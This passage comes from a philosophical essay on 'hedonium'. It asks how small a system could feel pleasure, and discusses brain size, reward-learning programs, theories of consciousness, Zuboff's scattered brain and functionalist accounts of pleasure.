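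Tomasik's divided brain implies that the exponent *a* is 1 if the division leaves the total feeling unchanged. Imagining 100 copies of a brain wired to the same body suggests a lower value. Together they would feel 100 times as much, but they would also send 100 times the usual signal, so the body would overreact to everything. Evolution could correct this by weakening the feelings, by making the body respond less to them, or both. The total feeling would then be between 1 and 100 times the original. If both corrections were equally large, it would be 10 times the original, the square root of 100, so *a* would be 0.5. The only reason to assume equal corrections is symmetry. A value above 1 might be right if feeling depends on connections, because the number of *possible* connections grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

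The exponent *a* may differ between pleasure and pain. If Epicurus was right that no pleasure exceeds complete freedom from pain, a larger brain might allow more intense suffering but not more intense pleasure, and *a* for pleasure could be close to 0.

Intensity may also not follow a power of *n*. It might rise steeply once a brain reached some size and then level off. The builder should choose the size with the most pleasure per neuron, which on such a curve could be much larger than a bee's brain and much smaller than a human's. The count should also leave out neurons that have nothing to do with pleasure, since the builder plans to delete them. A human brain may have far more or far less than 86,000 times as many neurons involved in pleasure as a bee's.

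The formula also assumes, as Bostrom argues, that identical minds each have their own experience. Making 86,000 small minds would probably take the fewest resources if they were all identical. If identical minds shared a single experience, their total pleasure would equal that of one bee, and to increase the total the builder would have to give each mind a slightly different pleasure. That might take extra machinery, but perhaps only a little.

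### Whether anyone could compare the intensities

Every row of the table compares a bee's pleasure with a person's, which nobody knows how to do. The same problem affects Shulman's idea that pleasure and pain could be equally energy-efficient. In a passage Knutsson quotes, Shulman proposes relying on agents' choices and judgements and on the “quantity of neuron-equivalents involved”. Knutsson wishes Shulman would explain how such data support equal efficiency.

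Choices can reveal a lot about one mind's feelings, but not how intense they are compared with another mind's. If a bee gives up a large drop of weak sugar water for a small drop of strong sugar water, it apparently prefers the strong one, and many such choices might even show by how much. But a bee never chooses between its own pleasure and a person's, so the bee's choices and the person's give two separate scales, like thermometers with unlabelled marks.

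Counting neuron-equivalents provides a common unit, but it assumes that pleasure is proportional to the amount of hardware that produces it, which sets *a* to 1. The count therefore can't show whether many small minds would have more pleasure than one large mind with the same total hardware, because it makes them equal by definition.

Counting just noticeable differences in pleasantness has a similar drawback. If a bee can distinguish ten steps between neutral and its best pleasure, and a person can distinguish a hundred, counting steps makes the person's best pleasure ten times as intense. Treating each creature's best pleasure as 100% of its range makes the two equal. The step count is right if Shevlin's expansion account is true, and wrong if the compression account is. Knutsson adds that it is unclear what a noticeable difference would be even for a fish, let alone for hardware built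 to produce as many such differences as possible.

Comparing a bee's pleasure with a human's would be easier if one mind could have both. If surgeons could gradually enlarge the circuits that produce a person's pleasure, the person might remember the earlier pleasures and say whether the new ones were stronger. But the surgery might also change how the person remembered or rated the pleasures, and it would show only how intensity changes with size in a human brain. The same test wouldn't work for bees, because a bee with enough brain to make the comparison would no longer be a bee.

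## A reward-learning program of a few lines

A program that learns from rewards can be far smaller than a bee's brain. The simplest ones store a handful of numbers and update them with a single rule. Researchers have compared those numbers to pleasure, joy and distress. If such a program felt pleasure, hedonium would be easy to make. Because anyone can read the whole program, it is a good test of how much a system's behavior could ever reveal about whether it feels pleasure.

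### The learning rule

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. To do this it keeps an estimate, called the value, of the reward that will follow from each situation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual rule for updating the estimate:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × next value − old value)

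The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose a program moves back and forth between two squares, A and B, forever. It gets a reward of 0 for moving from A to B and 1 for moving from B to A. The values of both squares start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

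| Step | Move | Reward | Prediction error | New value of the square it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | A: 0 |
| 2 | B to A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | B: 0.5 |
| 3 | A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | A: 0.225 |

At step 3 the program gets no reward, but the error is positive because it has reached a square from which it now predicts a reward. After many more steps, the values settle at about 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B. The errors then disappear, although the program still gets a reward on every second move. This program has no choices to make, but with a few more lines, a program can store a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value.

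### Which number would be the pleasure

The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes programs that model emotion using the reward, the average reward, the prediction error or the value.

The reward is the obvious candidate for pleasure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes rewards as "analogous to the experiences of pleasure or pain". Like a sweet taste, a reward arrives at a particular moment and does not depend on what the program expected. If reward is pleasure, the program in the example has a pleasure on every second move forever. But *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the same textbook, treats the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, because the program must not be able to change it. The program receives only a number,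 which it uses only to work out the prediction error.

The prediction error more plausibly works something like pleasure, since its sign determines whether a value goes up or down. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) identifies joy with a positive error and distress with a negative one. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) equate pleasure with reward but define happiness as the prediction error. They set aside whether the program consciously experiences either.

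"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents", which equates happiness with prediction error, also proves that a program with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero. Its rewards can still be better or worse than expected, but the differences cancel out on average. In one of the paper's examples, a program accepts a loss of 1 to reach a place where it gets a reward of 2 on every step. It is unhappy once, then happy until it has learned to expect the 2. If it couldn't learn, it would stay happy forever. A builder of hedonium could therefore set the learning rate to 0, so that the same reward exceeded the program's expectation every time. But the prediction error would then have no effect on anything, and functionalists disagree about whether a state that no longer plays its role still counts as pleasure.

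Berg's *Why Learning Requires Feeling* makes the boldest claim, that valence is identical to prediction error relative to a goal. Berg argues convincingly that a learner needs a signal with a direction, towards the goal or away from it. The further claim that this direction cannot be separated from how the signal feels is much less convincing, since a bank balance can also be positive or negative, and nobody thinks a negative balance feels bad to the bank's computer. Also, the closest thing in the brain to a prediction error is a burst of dopamine, which drives wanting rather than liking.

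The value is more like optimism than pleasure. Of the three quantities, only the value stays high on every move in the fully trained program, but a person can be optimistic about next week's holiday and still be bored this afternoon.

When the trained program leaves square A, its reward is 0, its prediction error is 0 and its value is 4.74. Whether it counts as feeling pleasure at that moment depends entirely on which of these numbers we call pleasure.

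### Why 0 and 1 work like −1 and 0

Even if everyone agreed that reward was pleasure, nobody could tell from the program's behavior whether it was feeling pleasure or pain.

Suppose a program has two buttons and presses one of them at every step, forever. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for always pressing left and 0 for always pressing right. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the rewards to 0 and −1, and the totals to 0 and −10. Left is still better by 10, so a trained program still presses left. In general, adding a constant *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the total for every course of action, which leaves their order unchanged. *Exercises 06*, a problem sheet for students, includes an exercise on proving a version of this elementary result.

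If reward is pleasure, the first program has endless pleasure and the second has none. If only the right button worked, the first would feel nothing and the second would be in endless pain, even though both would press the same button in the same way.

The two programs can differ while they are still learning. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that raising every reward makes a program cautious and lowering every reward makes it explore. If all values start at 0 and the program can only lose, the value of each button it tries falls below 0, so it moves on to the ones it has not tried. In a simple maze, subtracting a constant from every reward helped the program find the goal much sooner.

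This comes from the starting values, though it looks like a behavioral sign of pain. If the punished program starts with values of −10 instead of 0, its prediction errors match the rewarded program's at every step, so it learns in exactly the same way. Its reward is lower by 1 and its discounted next value is lower by 9, but the old value subtracted from their sum is lower by 10, so the differences cancel. This is an advantage of Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, because the sign of the error stays the same under a change that reverses the sign of the reward.

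In *Qualia Optimization* (2025), Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, describes a more general version of the problem. He assumes for the sake of argument that learning programs have feelings and looks for a formula that measures how good those feelings are. If the formula is total reward, a builder can add any number, such as 100, to every reward and have the program subtract it before using the reward. This can raise the total as high as the builder likes without changing what the program does.

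A computer stores a reward as a pattern of bits, and in Thomas's example the same eight bits can mean 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention for reading them. On the total-reward formula, the machine's pleasure would therefore depend on how an onlooker chose to read the bits, even if the builder changed nothing in the machine. Thomas shows that adding up prediction errors has the same weakness, since a builder can add a constant to the error and subtract it before each use.

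This is a strong objection to inferring pleasure from any stored number. It means that filling a warehouse with chips whose reward registers hold the number one million would not make hedonium. It doesn't show that learning programs feel nothing, because something other than the size of the number might determine how they feel.

### What could fix the sign

A program's behavior does depend on the sign of its rewards if it can end the task. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes training a robot to escape from a maze by giving it a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out. Thomas points out that adding a large enough bonus to each step would make such a program try to stay. With a bonus of 2, the reward for each step is 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying forever earns a total discounted reward of 10, while leaving earns none, so the robot stays.

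But this works only because the robot gets no reward for leaving. Suppose it also receives, when it leaves, all the bonuses it would have collected afterwards, worth 20 in total. It then hurries to the exit as it did originally, even though all its rewards are now positive. Its escape shows that being in the maze is worse than leaving, not that being there is unpleasant.

Bodily need might supply a zero point that doesn't depend on how anyone writes the numbers. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for going to recharge, and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Adding 3 to the reward at every step wouldn't change its choices, and the battery would still run down. Perhaps the robot's rewards are good when its battery is recharging, whatever their sign.

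One difficulty is that the designer could just as easily have rewarded the robot for draining its battery, and it would have pursued that equally well. Charge matters to the robot only because the designer chose to reward it. An animal's needs are different because an animal that ignores them dies, but it is unclear why this should make its states *feel* like anything. The other difficulty is that meeting a need shows only that things are getting better. A drink might take a thirsty animal from bad to less bad without giving it any pleasure.

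The zero could also be the program's own average reward, so that any reward above average is pleasant. Adding a constant to every reward then makes no difference, because the average shifts by the same amount. But a perfectly steady reward becomes neutral, which rules out constant pleasure.

Thomas prefers to measure how learning changes behavior. If a program had a 50% chance of pressing the left button and learning raises it to 60%, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the program has reinforced the action, which Thomas treats as good, and a ratio below 1 means it has inhibited the action. This ratio does not depend on how the machine represents its rewards. But a fully trained program would always score 1, so by this measure it would feel neither good nor bad. Reinforcement is also hard to define when a program's memory mixes habits with beliefs, because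 an action may become more likely only because the program's belief about where it is has changed. Thomas's later slides on the same work end without a formula he finds satisfying.

The most promising suggestion comes from rats, in which liking and disgust can change independently. A program could likewise have one signal that drives approach and another that drives withdrawal, with a natural zero where both are off. Changing a reward from 0 to −1 would then switch on the withdrawal signal, which changes the machine and not just how someone describes it. Reducing Suffering argues that a few firing neurons mean nothing in isolation, and that whether they amount to "I like this" or "bananas are yellow" depends on what the rest of the brain does with them. If that is right, a signal needs some machinery around it to count as pleasure. That machinery might be small, but few people think a robot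 vacuum cleaner is afraid when it backs away from stairs, even though it already has part of the machinery.

### Tomasik's case for a tiny amount of sentience

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that existing learning programs have a "very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". This conclusion depends on the claim that such programs are very slightly sentient. Tomasik reasons that sentience comes in degrees, that learning programs do a simplified version of what animal brains do when they learn, and that this kind of learning has a lot to do with an animal's well-being.

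The argument depends mostly on its first step. Tomasik thinks that "conscious" is a label people put on a cluster of processes. A few mental abilities are enough to suggest a mind to them, much as two eyes and a mouth are enough to suggest a face in a cloud or a piece of toast. One of Tomasik's examples is a program that checks a stored word called "mood" and outputs "smile" if the word is "happy". The program reflects on its own state only very crudely, and Tomasik does not consider it appreciably conscious.

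Another example is a robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy level. The robot sends whichever reading is furthest from its usual level of reward to all its other systems, which use it to adjust behavior and keep a record. This fits the outline of global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, even if it exists only inside a computer with no screen.

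Tomasik argues against a sudden threshold for consciousness because it would mean that two completely unconscious parents once had a fully conscious child, although the brains of parents and children differ very little. This is a good argument against consciousness arriving all at once, but it doesn't show that everything simpler has a little of it. Wings also evolved gradually, but earthworms have none, so a quality can come in degrees and still be completely absent from most things.

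Tomasik adds that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give some probability to learning programs having experiences that matter. That is hard to deny, but a small chance that a program feels something is different from certainty that it feels very little, and the same reasoning gives some probability to pocket calculators having such experiences. To get from learning to well-being, Tomasik relies on the close match between the learning rule and the brain's dopamine system, but that match is much better evidence of something like wanting than of anything like pleasure. And because of the zero point, even someone who accepts the whole argument can't tell whether a given program's tiny experiences are pleasant or painful.

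### Theories that fewer than ten neurons satisfy

Many theories of consciousness imply that such a small system feels something, a conclusion that few people will accept. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) took the features that various theories treat as the basis of consciousness and looked for the smallest network that has each one.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Smallest network |
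|---|---|
| A loop between perception and action | 2 neurons, one sensing temperature and one switching a heater |
| Recurrence, in which signals feed back | 2 neurons connected to each other |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | 3 connected neurons |
| Competition in which one signal wins and persists | 7 neurons: 3 competitors, 3 inputs and 1 controller |
| Complex organisation | 9 neurons in 3 loosely linked groups |

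If any of these features were enough for consciousness, the corresponding network would be conscious. Herzog and colleagues think nobody would want to call such a network conscious. The learning program has at least a loose kind of recurrence, since it uses each new value as the old value in a later calculation.

Herzog and colleagues also consider requirements a theorist might add. A minimum number of neurons doesn't help, because ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Attention requires only an extra input from a second small group of neurons. Requiring cognition doesn't help either, since a basic calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people can. They conclude that recurrence, attention and complexity may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient.

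The argument relies on the judgement that nine neurons feel nothing, which some theorists reject. Victor Lamme, who defends recurrence, accepts that small networks may have an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. In reply, Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if two three-neuron networks, each with its own consciousness, were connected. There might be one consciousness, two, or a new one for every loop. If there is one for every loop, a human brain should contain a vast number of consciousnesses, and it is unclear why people experience only one. The reply identifies a gap in Lamme's position but doesn't refute it.

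Other theorists never claimed to have a sufficient condition for consciousness. Stephen Grossberg, for example, holds that all conscious states are resonant, meaning that signals in a loop sustain one another, but he explicitly does not claim that all resonant states are conscious. That position is reasonable for studying human brains, which already have everything else consciousness needs, but it is useless to someone building hedonium, who has to know what the other requirements are. The theories that do give sufficient conditions imply that hedonium would be so easy to make that most people would count this as evidence against them.

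### Illusionism and the attempt to build a feeling program

Illusionism, a philosophical view, makes the builder's task look much more manageable. Illusionists accept that people enjoy things and that burns hurt, but deny that these states have a private, indescribable quality beyond what the brain is doing. They think people are convinced of such a quality because of how their brains represent their own states, and that science should explain this conviction.

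*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes an attempt to program a small part of that explanation. Buck Shlegeris wrote the code, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published the work. The program "experiences" colours as numbers from 0 to 255 and stores them in memory, but its reasoning component can use only the differences between them. It can therefore report whether the first colour was more like the second or the third, but when asked whether the fourth colour was number 20, it answers that it doesn't know.

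As a result, the program judges that its colours have definite qualities it cannot put into words, and that another program might see all the colours shifted or reversed. Similarly, the two-button program acts on the differences between its rewards, and nothing it does reveals where those rewards lie on the scale from pain to pleasure.

Muehlhauser did not think that the program was close to mattering morally, and the project ended there. Most of the code ran the theorem-proving software and explained nothing about consciousness. He had guessed that turning a proposed mechanism into code would clarify something interesting about 20% of the time, and he lowered that estimate. Explaining three or even five mechanisms would not make anyone doubt that human consciousness involved something more, and an explanation of ten would be so long that hardly anybody would read it. The program also has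 no pleasure or pain, and only produces judgements about colour.

The 2026 proposal that illusionists should try to build hedonium is more ambitious, though it contains no design. Its author, who puts the chance that illusionism is true at about 60%, compares consciousness to life. Biologists once looked for a vital force that made matter live, but once they had explained growth, reproduction and self-repair, there was nothing left for such a force to explain. If pleasure is similar, researchers need only work out what happens in people's brains when they judge that they are enjoying something, and then build the simplest system in which the same thing happens. There would be no further step that turns the machinery into a feeling, and so nothing that science could not check.

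Illusionism leaves open which parts of that machinery make up pleasure. People often laugh when they are happy, but most animals don't, so pleasure probably doesn't require laughter. It is less clear whether it requires planning, memory, wanting or the ability to notice one's own state, or how closely the copy must follow the workings of real neurons. Illusionists can't settle these questions by checking which parts produce phenomenal experience, because they think none of them do.

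It is especially hard to decide whether hedonium needs the ability to notice its own state. One reader of the proposal objected that, if illusionism is true, the project amounts to building a machine that falsely believes it feels pleasure. If that belief is essential, hedonium has to represent its own states, which is close to having the self-model that Bostrom's kind of efficiency would remove. If only the reactions underlying the belief matter, the machine can be much simpler, but then it is harder to say why the two-button program doesn't already qualify. An illusionist who thinks it doesn't has to name something that brains do and the program doesn't. A builder could then add that function, though this would make the hedonium less minimal.

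## Zuboff's scattered brain and the pleasure process run alone

We can look for the simplest system that feels pleasure by starting with a small program and adding functions, or by starting with a brain that certainly feels pleasure and taking things away. In *The Story of a Brain*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1981) imagined a strange version of the second approach, in which every neuron keeps firing as usual while the connections between neurons disappear.

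### A brain in more and more baths

In Zuboff's story, a rich young man loves having experiences, but a disease is destroying all of his body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a warm nutrient bath and attach a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They find out how brains fire in very pleasant situations and make his brain do the same. They all believe that a person's experience depends on the activity of the nervous system, whatever surrounds it.

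One night a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so the friends plan to join the severed connections with tiny wires. But signals would take slightly longer to cross the wires than to cross an intact brain, which would garble the pattern, and radio signals would have the same problem. So instead of transmitting signals between the hemispheres, the friends fit each one with a programmed cartridge that delivers, at the right moments, exactly the signals the other would have sent.

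The hemispheres no longer need to be in the same room, so the friends move one to a laboratory across town. Soon they see no reason to run both on the same day. More and more people want to take part, and the friends and their successors keep dividing the brain. Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant.

A worried colleague named Cassander objects that the team keeps dropping conditions that experience might need, and later doubters make the same objection. The table lists these conditions.

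| Change | What the brain loses |
|---|---|
| The brain leaves the body | Its normal surroundings |
| Wires join the hemispheres | Closeness between its parts |
| Programmed cartridges replace the wires | The effect of each part on the others |
| The halves run on different days | Activity in all parts at the same time |
| The parts face any direction | Their original arrangement in space |
| An attendant swaps a worn neuron for a fresh one | The original cells |

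Cassander's colleagues give the standard answers that neurons respond the same way wherever their signals come from, and that the brain, if attached to a mouth, would still report the experience.

Neither answer is convincing. A neuron in an ordinary head cannot detect that it is contributing to a view of a pond either, so what a neuron can detect does not settle what the brain experiences. A report from a mouth attached to the left hemisphere is no evidence that the two hemispheres share an experience. The mouth would give the same report if the team had thrown the right hemisphere away, because the cartridge would still supply the missing signals.

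An attendant named Spoilar finally concludes that if position, causes and timing don't matter, one neuron of each type could fire once and serve for every experience that involves neurons of that type. Ordinary heads already contain all the necessary firings, so every possible experience would already be happening and the project would be unnecessary. Worse, Spoilar's own experiences might come from unrelated firings like these. He would then have no reason to trust the observations that led people to believe in neurons.

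### Where the pleasure would end

The wires seem harmless, since neurons in a normal brain are already separate cells and some of their connections are many centimetres long. The team could have compensated for the delay by slowing every other connection by the same amount. Each hemisphere would then still have responded to the other, and only someone who thinks experience depends on closeness itself would have a reason to say that the experience had ended. Cassander mentions an "experiential field" but cannot say what it would be.

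The shared experience much more plausibly ends when programmed cartridges replace the wires. With wires, a change in the left hemisphere would have changed what happened in the right one, but with cartridges each hemisphere receives preprogrammed signals regardless of what the other does. If an experience consists of parts of a brain affecting one another, no single experience can include both hemispheres after this step. Running them on different days makes the loss more obvious but doesn't cause it.

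However, pleasure could outlast the shared experience. Within each hemisphere, billions of neurons affect one another as before. There might now be two smaller experiences, and either could be pleasant if one hemisphere can contain everything that pleasure requires. Each later division repeats this on a smaller scale. Halving 86 billion neurons 16 times leaves groups of about 1.3 million, slightly more than a bee has, but without the organisation of a bee's brain. After 37 halvings, each neuron is separated from all the others.

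If pleasure requires neurons to affect one another, it must disappear at some point between separating the hemispheres and separating the individual cells. The smallest piece that still felt good would be close to hedonium. Zuboff gives no way to work out its size, and questioning the pieces would not reveal it.

### Playing a recording back into the same neurons

The requirement that neurons affect one another can mean more than one thing, as a computer simulation shows. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) built a tiny artificial visual system with a light sensor, two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Each cortical neuron received signals from three of the others. Green light switched on both input nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on only one node, and only one neuron fired. The network stands in for whatever computation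 produces an experience, since nobody thinks that five simulated neurons see green. Readers can substitute a larger network.

The researchers recorded the voltage of every neuron during green light and then replayed the recording into the same neurons in two ways. In one, they overwrote each neuron's voltage with the recorded values, so the neurons had no effect on one another, like those in Zuboff's baths.

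The other way used a simulated voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only when they differ. When the network received red light during the green replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When it received green light during the green replay, the clamp injected nothing, because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording. The neurons drove one another exactly as they would have with the clamp off, but they could no longer respond differently to red light, because the clamp would have made them fire in the same way.

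Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. The clamp is a problem for computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. A computation includes rules for every possible input, and a network that can respond in only one way no longer follows those rules. If experience depends on the computation, connecting an idle clamp could weaken or end an experience without changing any brain activity.

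A functionalist could avoid this result by saying that only the actual sequence of activity matters. But then overwriting the voltages would also preserve the experience, and so would firing Zuboff's scattered neurons in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the states of almost anything that changes, even a rock, can be matched to the steps of a computation if only the actual sequence has to match.

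A better reply is that the clamp hides the neurons' capacities without removing them. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Likewise, the neurons keep all their connections and would respond normally to red light if someone unplugged the clamp. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system because it changes what the system would do. The functionalist can answer that the relevant system is the brain, to which the idle clamp has contributed nothing. This defence seems reasonable for the idle clamp, but it doesn't help with overwriting, where the neurons have stopped influencing one another.

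Someone could also drop the counterfactuals and require only that the neurons *actually* affect one another. The idle clamp would then leave the experience intact, while overwriting and Zuboff's cartridges would end it. But "affect" is hard to define. On a simple theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. With the clamp attached, each neuron would have fired even if its neighbours had been silent, so by this test its neighbours did not cause it to fire. Gidon and colleagues avoid the problem by treating causes as physical mechanisms, such as a signal that crosses a synapse and changes the voltage on the other side.

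Integrated information theory measures consciousness by the ways a system's parts could influence one another, so it also implies that an idle clamp can greatly reduce consciousness. Its defenders already hold that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it is doing, and that a brain could be conscious while all its neurons were silent, so they can accept this implication more easily than functionalists can.

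In a living brain the clamp would never be completely idle, because it would keep correcting random fluctuations in the neurons. This doesn't solve the problem for computational functionalism, because the theory is supposed to apply to computers too, and a computer can repeat a process exactly.

The parts of a pleasure process probably have to act on one another, though they may not have to be neurons. If replaying a recording of a happy brain could produce pleasure without any parts responding to one another, it would be hard to explain why rocks don't feel pleasure. Someone making hedonium therefore probably couldn't just record a happy brain once and play the recording forever.

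### Replacing neurons one at a time

David Chalmers (1995) makes the best-known argument for allowing other materials in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by how many parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input. He argues that any system that shares a conscious brain's functional organisation in enough detail has the same experiences.

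Suppose this is false and a silicon copy of a person would feel nothing. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. At some point during the replacement, the person's experience must disappear. If it disappears all at once, a single neuron makes the difference between a vivid experience and none, which is hard to believe.

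If it fades instead, there must be someone partway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe experiences the bright red uniforms as tepid pink and the noise of the crowd as a distant rumble. But his organisation is unchanged, so he still talks about the vivid colours and may complain about the noise. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, and concludes that the experience would not fade.

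In a companion argument, surgeons install a silicon copy of one small brain circuit next to the original, with a switch between them. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again to the person. The person would not notice, because their organisation would stay the same.

Real people can be badly wrong about their experiences, as when some people with brain damage insist that they can see although they are blind. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. Other critics doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle allows for this. The principle concerns systems that share a brain's organisation, and perhaps only systems made of neurons and similar cells can share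 it.

The argument supports Zuboff's wires, which would keep the hemispheres responding to each other, but not the cartridges or stripping. Replacing a person's memory with silicon keeps every causal relation between memory and pleasure, while deleting the memory removes those relations. Chalmers says his principle "does not even come into play" when a new system fails to duplicate the old organisation. He also points out that experience fades normally when people fall asleep, because their functioning changes too. If pleasure faded while an engineer removed language, memory and judgement, nobody would end up like Joe, because the ability to make judgements would be disappearing too.

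The argument is weaker than it looks even for replacing neurons, if the mind has already been stripped down. Suppose that such a mind feels pleasure, and an engineer swaps its neurons for more efficient chips without changing its organisation. Joe's case was absurd because he had so many false beliefs about his own experience. A mind with no beliefs cannot have false ones, so its pleasure could fade with each new chip without the mind being wrong about anything. Chalmers could reply that it would be arbitrary for organisation to determine experience in people but not in simpler minds. This is reasonable, but it relies on the laws of nature being simple rather than on the implausibility of a case like Joe's.

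### Pleasure as a role in a whole mind

Whether pleasure survives the removal of the rest of the mind depends on which causal relations make a state pleasure. This presents functionalists with a dilemma. If the relations include effects on memory, attention and choice, removing those effects removes the pleasure. If a roughly specified causal role within the process itself is enough, the pleasure survives, but trivial systems have it too. Requiring more detailed causal relations within the process might avoid both results, but functionalists would then have to explain why that detail matters.

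The case for including memory, attention and choice is that people normally recognise pleasure by its effects on them. Someone who enjoys a soup attends to the taste, remembers the restaurant and goes back. If a state had none of these effects, and its owner could not even notice it, it is hard to see why anyone would call it pleasure. The philosopher David Lewis held in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) that part of the role of pain is to cause the judgement that one is in pain. He denied that such a theory leaves out how pain feels, because in his view explaining what makes a state pain already explains how it feels.

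Yet Lewis did not think every pain has to play the usual role. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his thoughts to mathematics, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but consists of small cavities inflating in his feet. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, explains why neither standard theory allows for both. Strict functionalism excludes the madman because his state does not play the role of pain, while a theory that identifies pain with a human brain state excludes the Martian.

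Lewis proposed that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain *in the appropriate population*. The madman is in pain because his brain is in the state that plays that role in other people.

This probably gives a functionalist the best defence of stripping. Suppose some state of the ventral pallidum and neighbouring regions plays the role of pleasure in people. A piece of human brain tissue in the same state, with whatever sensation the pleasure needs, could then have "mad pleasure" even if that state had no effect on memory or choice.

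But the defence depends on which population is appropriate. In *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) lists Lewis's criteria. The population might be human beings, the creature's own group, a group in which the creature is not exceptional, or a natural kind such as a species. Schwitzgebel objects that a madman in pain could end his pain by killing everyone normal, because he would then no longer be an exception.

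Hedonium could lose its pleasure in a similar way without anyone dying. The first piece might count as a very abnormal human brain. But if a builder filled a galaxy with such pieces, they would form their own population, in which the supposed pleasure state did nothing that pleasure normally does. Making more hedonium could therefore stop all of it from feeling good, although nothing inside any piece had changed.

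One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested that the appropriate population could include members who have died. That would prevent the change, but Schwitzgebel replied that feelings would then depend on past events that may have left no trace in the creature. Raven (2012), in *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?*, considers it an advantage of Lewis's theory that it can explain cases where there seems to be no definite answer to whether something is in pain. Hedonium could be one of those cases. But it is much harder to accept that there is no fact about whether something feels good than to accept that no definite number of hairs makes a man bald.

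### Pleasure as a simple local role

If a pleasure state needs only a few nearby causes and effects, an engineer can keep it and remove most of the mind. Ned Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, shows how little such a role can require. Suppose a theory says that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the word "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist turns this into a definition of pain by replacing "pain" and "worry" with "some state". Block points out that anyone could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way, and that it would meet the definition without feeling pain.

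A pleasure machine would be just as easy to make. It would need a sugar sensor, a recording of "mmm" and a motor to turn it towards the sugar. Like reward-learning programs a few lines long, it would make hedonium easy to produce and almost impossible to take seriously.

Defenders of a simple role can accept that these machines have a very faint feeling. They can also say that intuitions about odd machines are unreliable. Chalmers gives them some support by observing that a mind made of a hundred billion neurons seems as bizarre as one made of a large crowd of people following rules.

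That is a good reply to another of Block's examples, a robot with a crowd of little men inside its head. Each man follows one simple rule: when a certain card is on the wall and a certain light goes on, he presses a button and puts up a different card. Together the men reproduce the whole functional organisation of a person, so anyone who thinks the robot is mindless may only be failing to imagine how much is going on inside it. The "ouch" machine reproduces only four causal links. Anyone who believes it feels pain has to believe that those four links are enough, and nothing scientists have learned about brains suggests that they are.

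Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them. He argues that every version of functionalism is one or the other. Adding detail to the definition excludes the "ouch" machine, but it may also exclude creatures that feel pain by some other mechanism. Chauvinism is the smaller problem for someone who only wants to make hedonium, because they need only one method that works.

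### Pleasure as fine local detail

Hedonium is most plausible if pleasure is a detailed pattern of activity in one part of the brain, too complicated for an "ouch" machine but not dependent on memory or choice. The hotspot experiments on rats suggest that this detail matters, since the effect on liking depends on the chemical as well as the place.

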